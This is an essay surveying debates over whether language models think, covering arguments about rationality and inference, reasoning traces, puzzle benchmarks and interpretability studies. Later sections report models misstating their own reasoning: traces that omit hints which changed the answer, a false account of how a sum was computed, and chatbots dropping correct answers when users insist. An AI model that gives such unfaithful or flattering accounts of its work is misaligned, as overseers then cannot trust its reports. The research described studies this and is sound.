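Like overconfident people, people who often reason badly can still think. It is less clear whether something could think if it almost never drew a conclusion that its evidence supported. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that it could not, and that ChatGPT would be in this position if it thought at all. Their argument has two premises:

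1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.

Together these imply that ChatGPT does not think, since otherwise it would be both rational and not rational.

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, explain what "rational" means here. A thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or confirm the belief it ends with. Someone who believes that it rained last night and concludes that the ground is wet has made a correct inference, even if a tarpaulin kept the ground dry. (Engineers also use "inference" to mean simply running a trained model, which is a different thing.)

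### Evidence about words, conclusions about the world

An example from Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) helps explain the second premise. A user gives a language model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and it adds "Neil Armstrong". In Shanahan's view, the user has really asked which words are likely to come next in human writing, rather than a question about the Moon.

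If the model does think, then on Stoljar and Zhang's account it concludes that Armstrong was the first person to walk on the Moon from the evidence that "Neil Armstrong" tends to follow those other words. But a fact about word order does not by itself support a conclusion about astronauts. Someone who knew no Hungarian but had memorised which Hungarian words tend to follow which could complete a Hungarian sentence about the Moon without having any reason to believe anything about the Moon. Stoljar and Zhang think the model would constantly confuse words with the things they stand for.

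They allow that the model's conclusions might be about words too, but think this would do little to show that the model thinks, since its correct inferences would then only be about words. This concession seems to damage their argument more than they recognize. If the inferences are correct, the model is rational in their sense and the second premise is false. The model could then be a thinker with a very narrow range of subjects.

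Another problem is that a model shaped by patterns among words during training need not have beliefs about those patterns. Patterns of light on the retina shape what people believe about their surroundings, but most people have no beliefs about their retinas.

Researchers can test whether a model's internal states represent only words or also what the words are about. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) reviews many such studies. In one, researchers recovered the locations of places and the dates of events from the internal activity of Llama 2, a model trained only on text. In another, researchers gave GPT-3 small grids of numbers labelled with only some of the compass directions, such as north and east, and it could then name the others. It still could when they rotated the grids so that the usual names no longer fitted, so it was probably not relying on memorised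 examples.

A model may contain information that it never uses, so researchers also study what its internal activity does. Tracing the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found that it combined separately stored facts to answer questions. For instance, a model can name the capital of the state that contains Dallas by combining the fact that Dallas is in Texas with the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. If a model works like this, it is hard to maintain that its only evidence is that some words tend to follow others.

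Mathematics also poses a problem for the second premise. Millière and Buckner report that language models are increasingly good at competition problems that require valid step-by-step proofs. In a formal proof, whether one line follows from another depends on the form of the symbols, so the gap between evidence about symbols and the conclusion is much smaller than it is for a conclusion about the Moon.

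Language models would be more likely to fail a stricter standard. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that any system that works by predicting the next word will make incoherent forecasts. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and a 60% probability to no rain. Someone could sell it two bets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. The model would spend $1.20 and win only $1. Goldstein also argues that a model's preferences must sometimes run in a circle, so that the model would pay to swap A for B, B for C and C for A. But people have incoherent beliefs and preferences too, and Stoljar and Zhang require only that most of a thinker's inferences be correct.

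### What kind of claim is the first premise?

According to Gottlieb and colleagues, Stoljar and Zhang offer the first premise as a "by-and-large" claim, compatible with the many experiments in which people make systematic mistakes. Stoljar and Zhang do not think it is true by definition or in every possible world. They support it by imagining an individual whose beliefs never support any of its conclusions. They think it would be better to suppose that this individual is not a thinker than that it is a thinker irrational to that degree.

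This judgement has some appeal. Davidson held that a belief gets its content from its place among other beliefs, and a supposed belief about rain that never led to a sensible conclusion about umbrellas, puddles or clouds would hardly be about rain. But the imagined individual is *never* right, whereas Stoljar and Zhang's definition of "rational" requires a thinker to be right *most of the time*. Something that drew correct conclusions a third of the time would not be rational by their definition, but their imagined case gives no reason to deny that it thinks. Their argument therefore works only if ChatGPT is nearly always wrong, and they cannot show that just by collecting its mistakes.

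The words "by and large" also weaken the conclusion if they allow for thinkers that are not generally rational, as well as for occasional mistakes. Birds by and large fly, but a zoologist who finds a flightless animal with feathers and a beak can still classify it as a bird. If the premise is a generalisation about humans and other animals, ChatGPT could be the first exception, much as Goodall's chimpanzees were an exception to "man the tool-maker".

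### A bad inference is still an inference

Gottlieb and colleagues reply that irrationality is a sign of thinking. To be irrational is to make incorrect inferences, and making an inference, even an incorrect one, is a kind of thinking. A teacher who finds a mistake in a pupil's proof concludes that the pupil reasoned badly, not that the pupil did not reason. A rock is *arational* rather than irrational, meaning that standards of good and bad reasoning do not apply to it.

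They check this against several theories of inference. Paul Boghossian holds that people infer a conclusion only if they take their premises to support it, but people can mistake a bad reason for a good one. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum hold that a mind makes an inference when it applies a formal rule built into it, and their theory doesn't require the rule to be a good one. A mind might have a rule that leads from "if it rained, the ground is wet" and "the ground is wet" to "it rained", even though the ground could be wet because someone used a hose.

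This argument is convincing about single inferences, but it does not refute the first premise. Stoljar and Zhang could agree that anything irrational thinks, but add that nothing could be irrational in *most* of its inferences. Similarly, someone who makes an illegal move in chess may still be playing chess, but not if all their moves are illegal.

To refute the premise, Gottlieb and colleagues need a thinker that is mostly wrong. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory allows for one, because a mind can have a good rule built into it but rarely follow it if something keeps interfering. A person with a high fever might lose track of nearly every argument and still be thinking. Someone who holds that beliefs get their content from mostly sensible use could reply that the fever is temporary, and that the person's beliefs got their content from being used sensibly when the person was well.

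### Thinking only by association

Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that if language models think at all, they make no inferences and only move from one thought to another by association. Thinking of Paris may make someone think of France, and the word "unscrupulous" may bring lawyers to mind without the person concluding that any lawyer is unscrupulous. People ordinarily call this thinking, but it is neither rational nor irrational, so Gottlieb and colleagues do not believe that the models are irrational.

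The claim is conditional, because Gottlieb and colleagues do not try to show that language models have thoughts. It is also about more than hardware, since a neural network could in principle carry out inferences, as a brain can.

Their test relies on a difference in how associations and inferences change. Suppose someone eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian dish of dried fish soaked in lye, and is violently sick. They later learn that the fish had been poisoned. This gives them a good reason not to blame lutefisk, but the smell will still make them feel ill. To weaken the association, they could smell lutefisk many times without being sick (extinction) or pair the smell with something pleasant (counterconditioning). Gottlieb and colleagues propose that if only extinction or counterconditioning, not reasons, can directly change a step from one thought to another, the step is probably associative.

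They then consider four ways to change what a language model does:

- **Training it on more text.** A toy model that has seen only Chomsky's sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will always follow "sleep" with "furiously". After enough training on Wikipedia, it will write "peacefully" instead. Gottlieb and colleagues class this as extinction.
- **Training it on human ratings.** A model that tells users "that's a stupid question" gets low scores until it stops. They class this as counterconditioning, since the scores attach a negative value to the response.
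- **Changing its settings.** Raising the "temperature" makes a model choose less likely words more often. This is like putting an electrode in someone's brain, which could disrupt inferences and associations alike, so it reveals nothing about which of them the model makes.
- **Talking to it.** This looks most like giving a reason, and it is the hardest case for their view.

### Does correcting a chatbot give it a reason?

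If a chatbot says that Baltimore is the capital of Texas and a user points out that Baltimore is not in Texas, the chatbot will usually change its answer. It can also find a rule from a few examples in a message. If 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, it can work out that 4 goes with 9 (y = 2x + 1). Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this looks like learning and not much like association.

They nevertheless deny that the model acts on a reason the user has given it. To act on a reason, a thinker must believe it. They hold that a model's beliefs, if it has any, depend on its weights, which do not change during a conversation, so it cannot come to believe what the user says. They also consider whether a message might guide the model rationally by directing its attention, but they think attention is open to rational criticism only when an inference controls it. Anyone who appealed to attention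 would therefore already have to know that the model makes inferences.

The argument about weights is weak because a belief need not be lasting to serve as a reason. Some people with severe amnesia can follow an argument and change their minds, even though they forget the conversation within minutes. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgements as thoughts, alongside standing beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish a model's weights from its activations, the temporary patterns of activity as it processes a text, and argue that activations can represent the world truly or falsely. If so, a model's activations could hold the information that Baltimore is not in Texas, and the model could act on it without any change to its weights.

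Gottlieb and colleagues also accept that conversation does not seem to be extinction or counterconditioning, so a chatbot's change of answer fits neither side of their test. In the lutefisk example, telling the person about the poison did not change how they felt, whereas telling a chatbot something relevant often changes its answer at once.

A chatbot changing its answer after a user objects does not prove that it made an inference. The user's message changes which words are likely to come next, and chatbots sometimes abandon a correct answer just because a user insists that it is wrong. A good experiment would compare relevant reasons with irrelevant remarks. Researchers could tell a model that an invented man, Tom, has his car parked outside his house, and ask how likely it is that Tom is at home. They could then add either that the car has not started for a week or that Tom washed it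 last week. Both remarks are about the car, but only the first makes its presence weaker evidence that Tom is home. A model that responds to reasons should become less confident only after the first remark. It should also change related answers, such as whether Tom could give someone a lift.

### Learning a rule through training

Another weakness of the test is that how a system learned a step may not show what kind of step it is. A child may learn long division through marks and gold stars but still learns a procedure. Hardly anyone could be argued out of inferring "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet", but that does not make the inference an association.

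Gottlieb and colleagues support their view with evidence that transformers do not bind variables, meaning they do not keep track of which value belongs to which symbol. Millière and Buckner describe newer evidence that transformers can learn to do this. Researchers trained one on simple programs in which it had to find a variable's value by following a chain of assignments, such as a = 7, b = a and c = b. It relied on shallow shortcuts at first but eventually developed a mechanism that could follow the chain whatever the letters and numbers were. The researchers confirmed this by altering the model's internal activity. The mechanism followed a rule, even though it was a product of training, like "peacefully" in the toy model.

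That transformer was trained for one task, and ordinary language models may be less orderly. Another study found that language models can form a general circuit for syllogisms, but that world knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it when the conclusion conflicts with that knowledge. As in people, association seems to interfere with inference, which could not happen if the models had only association.

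The test fits newer reasoning models even less well. Developers train these models to write intermediate text before they answer, which lets them solve problems that require more consecutive steps than a model can take in a single pass through its network. The weights stay fixed throughout, so by Gottlieb and colleagues' argument, nothing the model writes could give it a reason to change its mind. Yet a model may write a provisional answer, write that this answer breaks a condition in the question, and then give a different one. All four methods on their list are things that people do to a model, but here the model changes its answer without anyone intervening. Researchers would still have to check that the written steps influenced the final answer.

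### Lions, giraffes and flexible categories

Cameron Buckner, who coined "anthropofabulation", developed a theory of inference in 2019 that would make the choice between association and inference much less important. He wanted it to cover animals and infants, which may have no formal rules or views about what supports what. Gottlieb and colleagues describe his example of lions in an African game reserve. Lions do not usually hunt giraffes, because a giraffe's kick can kill. These lions have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed cannot kick them, so they treat giraffes as prey there and as dangerous elsewhere.

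Buckner considers this a basic kind of inference. The lioness judges how similar the situation is to others she has known, and she interprets an ambiguous cue according to its context. If a storm has left the sand slightly too shallow to hold the giraffe's legs, she may misjudge the situation and get kicked in the head. Gottlieb and colleagues use the example to show that Buckner's theory, too, counts bad inferences as inferences, but the theory is a problem for their own conclusion. Buckner regards inference as a refined form of association, so a language model that thinks only by association might still be making inferences.

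They reply that the line between the two need not be sharp, as long as extinction and counterconditioning are the only direct ways to change a language model. But if sufficiently flexible associations are inferences, we cannot tell whether a model infers from how it changes.

One objection to Buckner's standard is that it is too low. If putting things into categories were enough, the program that recognised horses by a tag in the corner of the photograph would be making inferences. But that program would not meet the standard, because it could not adjust when the tag appeared on a picture of a car. Millière and Buckner say that a language model would need general procedures that are sensitive to structure, not just memorised responses to particular inputs. Researchers can look for such procedures, but they would still have to decide how much flexibility is enough.

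Boghossian's followers could object that the lioness does not take anything as a reason. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, suggests that taking premises to support a conclusion can be unreflective. Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are humans the only rational animals?*, likewise argue that animals can be rational by responding to evidence without reflecting on it. The scrub jays that stopped looking for worms after learning how fast worms rot seem to be a good example. Requiring thinkers to be rational therefore need not exclude machines or creatures without language.

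### Starting from what ChatGPT seems to do

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start instead from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it. They argue that answering a question requires beliefs about the subject and an intention to answer, and that those states require others, so anyone who accepts the observation should accept that ChatGPT has a whole network of beliefs, desires and intentions. They think people mean such observations literally and are neither speaking loosely nor pretending.

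They warn against concluding from a system's failures that it has no mind. Children give irrelevant answers, make things up and burst into tears because an imaginary friend told them to, and nobody concludes that they do not think. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. Many people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Early or small language models often did the same. The mistake suggests that people and models were both matching a familiar pattern, but it does not show that this is all either can do.

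The most serious objection to Cappelen and Dever is that "answer" has a weaker and a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, answering means producing a suitable reply, which ChatGPT does, but so would Block's machine with its table of stored conversations. The stronger sense requires beliefs and intentions, and a sceptic will not accept Cappelen and Dever's starting observation that ChatGPT answers questions in that sense, since people can be wrong about what they observe, as many were when they thought they saw Hans answering arithmetic questions.

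A philosopher could also reverse the argument. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions, and that their answers are therefore not meaningful. Cappelen and Dever start from the view that the answers are meaningful and infer the intentions. Both sides can agree that meaningful answers require intentions, so settling the dispute requires other evidence.

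Grzankowski and colleagues defend a more cautious version of Cappelen and Dever's approach. They think it is reasonable to attribute beliefs and desires to a system that behaves as if it has them, until there is a specific reason not to, such as a failure to generalise. If a pupil does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor should suspect that the pupil has memorised the questions. Grzankowski and colleagues would be much slower to attribute consciousness.

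### Beliefs, desires and stable goals

Goldstein and Levinstein look for that other evidence. They start from theories of belief and desire, most of which require both internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models have the representations, but they are less sure about the dispositions. Models' behavior in games suggests that the models may form plans to reach goals, though Goldstein and Levinstein do not consider this decisive.

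Levinstein's own work with Daniel Herrmann gives a good reason to be careful about calling the representations beliefs. According to Millière and Buckner, the two tested probes, which are programs that researchers had trained to detect from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true. The probes did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. They had apparently learned to detect something that often accompanies truth, such as being the sort of simple positive sentence one finds on Wikipedia. This shows that researchers can mistake something else for beliefs, though it does not show that the model had none.

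It is also unclear whether chatbots have desires. A chatbot's answers can vary with the wording of a question, and developers or users can give it a new character with a few lines of instructions. If its apparent goals change just as easily, it may be better to say that it is playing a part than that it wants anything. But people also behave differently at work and at home, and give different answers when someone rephrases a question. Before testing the models, researchers would therefore need to choose a standard of stability that people can meet.

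### Which premises could evidence overturn?

| Premise | What would count against it |
| --- | --- |
| Thinkers mostly make correct inferences (Stoljar and Zhang) | A creature that clearly thinks but usually reasons badly |
| If ChatGPT made inferences, they would mostly be incorrect (Stoljar and Zhang) | Evidence that it reaches conclusions about the world by using representations of the world |
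| A bad inference is still an inference (Gottlieb and colleagues) | No observation, because it depends on what an inference is |
| Training can directly change the steps a language model takes, but reasons cannot (Gottlieb and colleagues) | A model that revises its conclusions for relevant reasons but not for irrelevant remarks |
| ChatGPT answers questions (Cappelen and Dever) | A discovery that it works like Block's table of stored replies |
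| Answering requires beliefs and intentions (Cappelen and Dever) | Probably no observation, because it depends on what "answering" means |

People can also define terms in ways that protect some of the empirical premises from evidence. If Gottlieb and colleagues count a model as responding to a reason only when its weights change, no ordinary conversation could provide a counterexample. Similarly, someone who refuses to call any creature a thinker once it reasons badly enough is treating Stoljar and Zhang's first premise as a definition, although Stoljar and Zhang say it isn't one.

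## Reasoning traces: what makers of AI call "thinking"

The companies that build language models have given "thinking" their own meaning. When OpenAI announced o1-preview in 2024, it promised models that could "spend more time thinking through problems" before responding, as quoted by ITPro. Google soon released Gemini Flash Thinking, and Anthropic added an "extended thinking" setting to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In each case, the word refers to text that the model writes before its answer. Engineers call this text a reasoning trace or a chain of thought, and they call models trained to write it reasoning models.

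### How a model learns to write a trace

A model writes a trace one token at a time, as it writes anything else. If someone asks for 17 × 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that the total is 408, and then give 408 as its answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model can read the 340 when it adds up the total. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens also lets it do more computation on the problem.

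At first, people got traces by asking for them. In 2022 researchers found that models did better at arithmetic when the request included examples with the working shown. Developers then began to train models to write traces. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained a model called R1. An early version attempted each problem several times, and a program checked the final answers. The training algorithm adjusted the weights to make the text of successful attempts more likely and that of failures less likely. The model's score on a competition for strong high-school mathematicians rose from 15.6% to 71%. Its traces also grew longer, and it began to go back and check its work.

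The model received a second reward for putting its trace between two markers that contained the word "think". DeepSeek had therefore labelled the text as thinking before the model wrote any of it. Neither reward depended on whether the steps in the trace were correct.

### What the label adds

This use of "thinking" is a stipulated definition, so nobody can refute it. By that definition, reasoning models think. It also implies that a model stops thinking when a user turns off the reasoning setting, even if its answers stay the same, and that a program that printed the alphabet before each answer would be thinking.

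Most people who read that a model is "thinking" will assume it is doing more than writing. They may suppose that a longer text means better thinking, or that the text shows how the model reached its answer. Researchers have tested both assumptions.

*TuringSpace* (2026) reports a test of ten models on 125 interactive tasks. Raising the amount of thinking for four of the models improved only some of them. When all ten were set to a medium amount of thinking, the models that wrote longer traces generally did worse (r = −0.75). The stronger models wrote much more on hard tasks than on easy ones, while the weaker models wrote about the same amount on both. The length of a trace is therefore a poor measure of how well a model is thinking.

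### *The Illusion of Thinking*

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published the best-known test of reasoning models, *The Illusion of Thinking*, in June 2025. They wanted problems that the models had not seen, because they suspected that published mathematics tests had leaked into the training data. Part of their evidence was that people did better on one competition's 2025 problems than on its 2024 problems, while models did worse. They chose four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules, and wrote programs to check every move.

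| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves | About 7 to 9 disks |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a line with one empty space | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves | About 4 of each colour |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents over a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for 3 pairs | About 3 pairs |
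| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks, moving only the top ones | Depends on the arrangement | Between 4 and 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1, depending on its settings |

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking setting, and DeepSeek-R1 with a similar DeepSeek model that does not write traces. Each model had 25 attempts at each size of puzzle and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On the smallest puzzles, the models without traces did as well or better. Traces helped on medium puzzles. On the largest, accuracy fell to zero with or without traces.

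The traces got longer as the puzzles got harder but, more surprisingly, began to get shorter near the point of collapse, although the models were mostly well below their length limits. In its traces for easy puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early and then went on to consider wrong ones. On harder puzzles it found the solution late, and on the hardest it never did.

Giving the models a procedure for solving the puzzle made little difference. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen few large River Crossing puzzles in training because these are rarer on the web. They conclude that the reasoning these models develop does not generalise beyond a certain level of complexity.

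### Why did the models fail?

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The clearest objection is that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, yet the original experiment counted every failure to solve it as a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues have since limited their analysis to smaller puzzles, but they point out that the models were already failing at three pairs, which is solvable.

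Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the puzzle. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat that held four, but had great difficulty with five pairs in a boat that held three. The larger boat makes the puzzle easier because two pairs can cross and one pair can come back, over and over, without leaving an actor unprotected. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning the puzzle requires.

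Lawsen also argues that the models stopped writing because the solutions were too long. In someone else's attempt to repeat the experiment, a model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But by Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for twelve disks, and most models failed before nine. Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came around the fortieth, whereas a model that had only stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list.

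Lawsen then asked several models to write a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that the models could produce the general method, but it is weaker evidence that they could work it out themselves, since many textbooks contain the same program.

*Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, complains that Shojaee and colleagues overlooked mundane explanations. One such explanation is that a longer solution offers more chances to slip. Suppose a model knows the method and makes each move correctly with the same probability. Its chance of a perfect solution would be:

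| Disks | Moves | If 99% of moves are right | If 99.9% of moves are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost 0% | 2% |

Accuracy would collapse in both columns even though the model would be using the right method throughout. A sudden collapse is therefore not a sign that a model has stopped reasoning or was never reasoning.

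Occasional slips don't explain everything, however. If Claude's first wrong move with eight disks comes at about move 40, it gets roughly one move in 40 wrong. At that rate it would finish a five-disk puzzle less than half the time, but it solved those almost perfectly, so it must have made mistakes at a higher rate in the larger puzzle. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, and it still failed at around eight disks. When two copies of Gemini took turns, they began to struggle at four disks, often moving disks back and forth legally without getting closer to the goal. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) let a model make one move at a time and see the result, but this did not delay the collapse either.

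The 2025 models seem to have been bad at keeping track of long sequences of moves. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, welcomes Apple's result but admits that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, and nobody concludes that those people cannot think.

The shortening traces are harder to interpret. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that the model in some way recognises that a puzzle is too hard for it. This would resemble the monkeys that declined a memory test when they had forgotten the picture. But the monkeys got some food for declining, whereas a model gained nothing by giving up on a puzzle. Its shorter traces may only reflect a tendency to write answers of ordinary length.

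### Later models, and a million moves without a mistake

Later models have failed in similar ways when they had to do everything in writing. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. Accuracy again fell sharply once the puzzles passed a certain size. Utsho and colleagues had proposed that accuracy would fall gradually if the models were reasoning and abruptly if they were matching patterns. But they point out that small errors multiply over a long Tower of Hanoi solution, which would produce an abrupt fall in either case.

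*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports testing two newer models, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, on a different task whose depth the researchers could increase. At a depth of 15, Sol got all ten problems right and Opus got six. At a depth of 127, each got 3 out of 100. When the researchers let the models use tools for the exact computation, 44 of 50 answers to deep problems were right.

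Shojaee and colleagues refused to let models use tools, comparing this to letting a student use software for integration in a mathematics exam. The restriction is reasonable if the aim is to test unaided calculation. But choosing a suitable tool and giving it the right instructions can take reasoning, and people who use pencil and paper for a long sum are still thinking.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They made a separate request to a language model for each move and repeated it until one answer was ahead by a fixed number of votes. They also threw out badly formatted replies, because these were more likely to be wrong. If a model gives the right answer with probability *p*, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right one wins by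 *k* votes is:

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

If a model is right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a lead of four votes reduces the chance of error to about 1 in 96 million per move. The model would then have about a 99% chance of completing the whole puzzle.

Fairly small models without reasoning traces were good enough for this. Meyerson and colleagues had already divided the task into single moves, so no model had to plan the solution. The models' success is therefore little evidence of whether they could reason, and the earlier failures could have been slips over many steps, like an accountant's mistakes in a long column of figures.

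### Proofs that nobody had written

Mathematical research is a better test of whether models can do more than repeat familiar solutions. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed it with computer checks.

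Pfungst's main test of Hans was to ask questions when nobody present knew the answer. The Riemann hypothesis met that condition better than any number card, because nobody had ever proved it. Claude therefore could not have memorised a proof, and no questioner knew one to give away. Random search would not have found one either, because even with only ten choices for each line, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible proofs of a hundred lines. A checker can reject bad steps, but something has to suggest good ones often enough for the search to succeed.

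Claude did not work alone, however. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge's description of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The quotation does not show exactly how the two divided the reasoning. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Human guidance explains less of this work. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes Lean among mathematicians.

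These results are strong evidence that the models reason, in the sense of working out what follows from what, and they make it implausible that models can only rearrange solutions they have seen. They don't show that the models reason as mathematicians do, that they do so consciously, or that they would reason equally well about a subject where they get no feedback on their mistakes. The proofs are also compatible with the puzzle results, because a mistake in one line of Lean produces an error message, whereas a mistake at the fortieth move of a puzzle can ruin everything that follows.

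### Is the trace a record of the reasoning?

A model might reason well and still write a trace that does not show how it reasoned. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and colleagues argue that people should not call traces thoughts. Training of the kind DeepSeek used rewards the final answer, so it does not ensure that the steps are valid or that the model relied on them. Traces often contain words like "wait" and "aha", which make them sound like a person working something out. Kambhampati and colleagues worry that readers will trust the answers more than they should.

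Their evidence includes experiments in which they trained small transformers to find paths through mazes. The training examples contained the steps of a standard search procedure, so a program could check whether the model's own traces were valid. Models sometimes wrote an invalid trace and then gave a correct path. The researchers also trained a model on mazes paired with traces from other, unrelated mazes. This model did about as well as one trained on correct traces, and better on some unfamiliar mazes.

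A trace can therefore improve a model's answers without being a sensible argument for them. The extra tokens may help by giving the model more computation, or the model may use them in a way unrelated to their usual meaning. But these models were small and learned only about mazes. A large model has already learned from ordinary text what usually follows "340" and "therefore", so it may be more likely to use the meaning of its trace.

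Traces can also leave out what mattered. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its trace mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. For DeepSeek-R1 the figure was 39%. (Pfungst's volunteers did not realise that his gestures had affected them either, so an incomplete report is not a sign that no thinking took place.)

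Millière and Buckner compare a trace with the notes of a person working through a proof on paper. Each step the person writes is a key input to the next, but a model may not use its trace this way. Changing the trace is one way to test this. If someone changes 340 to 350 in the multiplication above and the model then answers 418, it was using what it had written. If it still answers 408, it either noticed the mistake or worked out the answer some other way. The result may well differ between problems, so no single experiment can show whether traces in general are thoughts.

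### What happens inside the model

Researchers can also study a model's internal activity instead of what it writes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered without writing a reasoning trace. They built a simplified copy of the model whose parts corresponded to recognisable things, such as Texas or a particular rhyme, and traced how the parts affected one another. They then checked their explanations by changing the matching activity in the original model.

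In this research, the model combined two facts to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. If the model had only memorised a phrase linking Dallas with Austin, the replacement should not have had that effect.

In another experiment, the first line of a rhyming couplet ended with "grab it", and the model completed the couplet with a line about a starving rabbit. Activity representing "rabbit" appeared before the model had written the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted activity representing "green" instead, it wrote a line that ended in "green". The model was still producing one word at a time, but those words led to an ending it had represented in advance.

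The third example was the sum 36 + 59. One part of the model estimated the total, while another calculated from the 6 and the 9 that it must end in 5. Together these gave 95. But when someone asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It had apparently learned this explanation separately from the method it used.

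These experiments concern different senses of "think". The Dallas question provides evidence of reasoning, and the couplet provides evidence of considering something absent. The addition problem provides evidence against relying on the model's own description of how it reasons. In all three cases the interesting steps happened without a reasoning trace, so they don't count as thinking under the companies' definition.

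The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and a simplified copy can miss part of what the real model does. Other models may be less orderly. Millière and Buckner's 2026 review describes further research on Othello-GPT, the small model that represents the positions of pieces on a board. Othello-GPT seems to keep track of the board with many local rules that sometimes conflict, rather than a single procedure. It is hard to say whether such a collection of rules amounts to reasoning, but the rules would explain why a model can do well on most positions and fail on a few that look no harder.

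### "It's just predicting the next word"

Some critics think none of these findings matter, because a language model only predicts the next word. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) call this kind of argument "Justaism", a label for claims that a model is "just" something simple. They object that people who make such claims often don't specify what ability the model lacks.

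They compare the argument with one about evolution. Natural selection favours creatures that leave more descendants, so one could call people "just next-child producers", but the same selection also produced brains that can do mathematics. Similarly, a model may predict human writing better if it learns something about the reasoning behind it. Some theories of the brain also treat prediction as its basic task. If a simple predictive goal ruled out thought, those theories would imply that people do not think.

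Hussain and colleagues admit the comparison is imperfect. Evolution took place in a richer environment than a collection of text, and it may have been more likely to produce thought. They want researchers to investigate whether models think, using the same standards they apply to people.

According to Grzankowski and colleagues, a critic who wants to explain away a model's apparent thinking must show that their own explanation is incompatible with the explanation that the model thinks, and that it is the better of the two.

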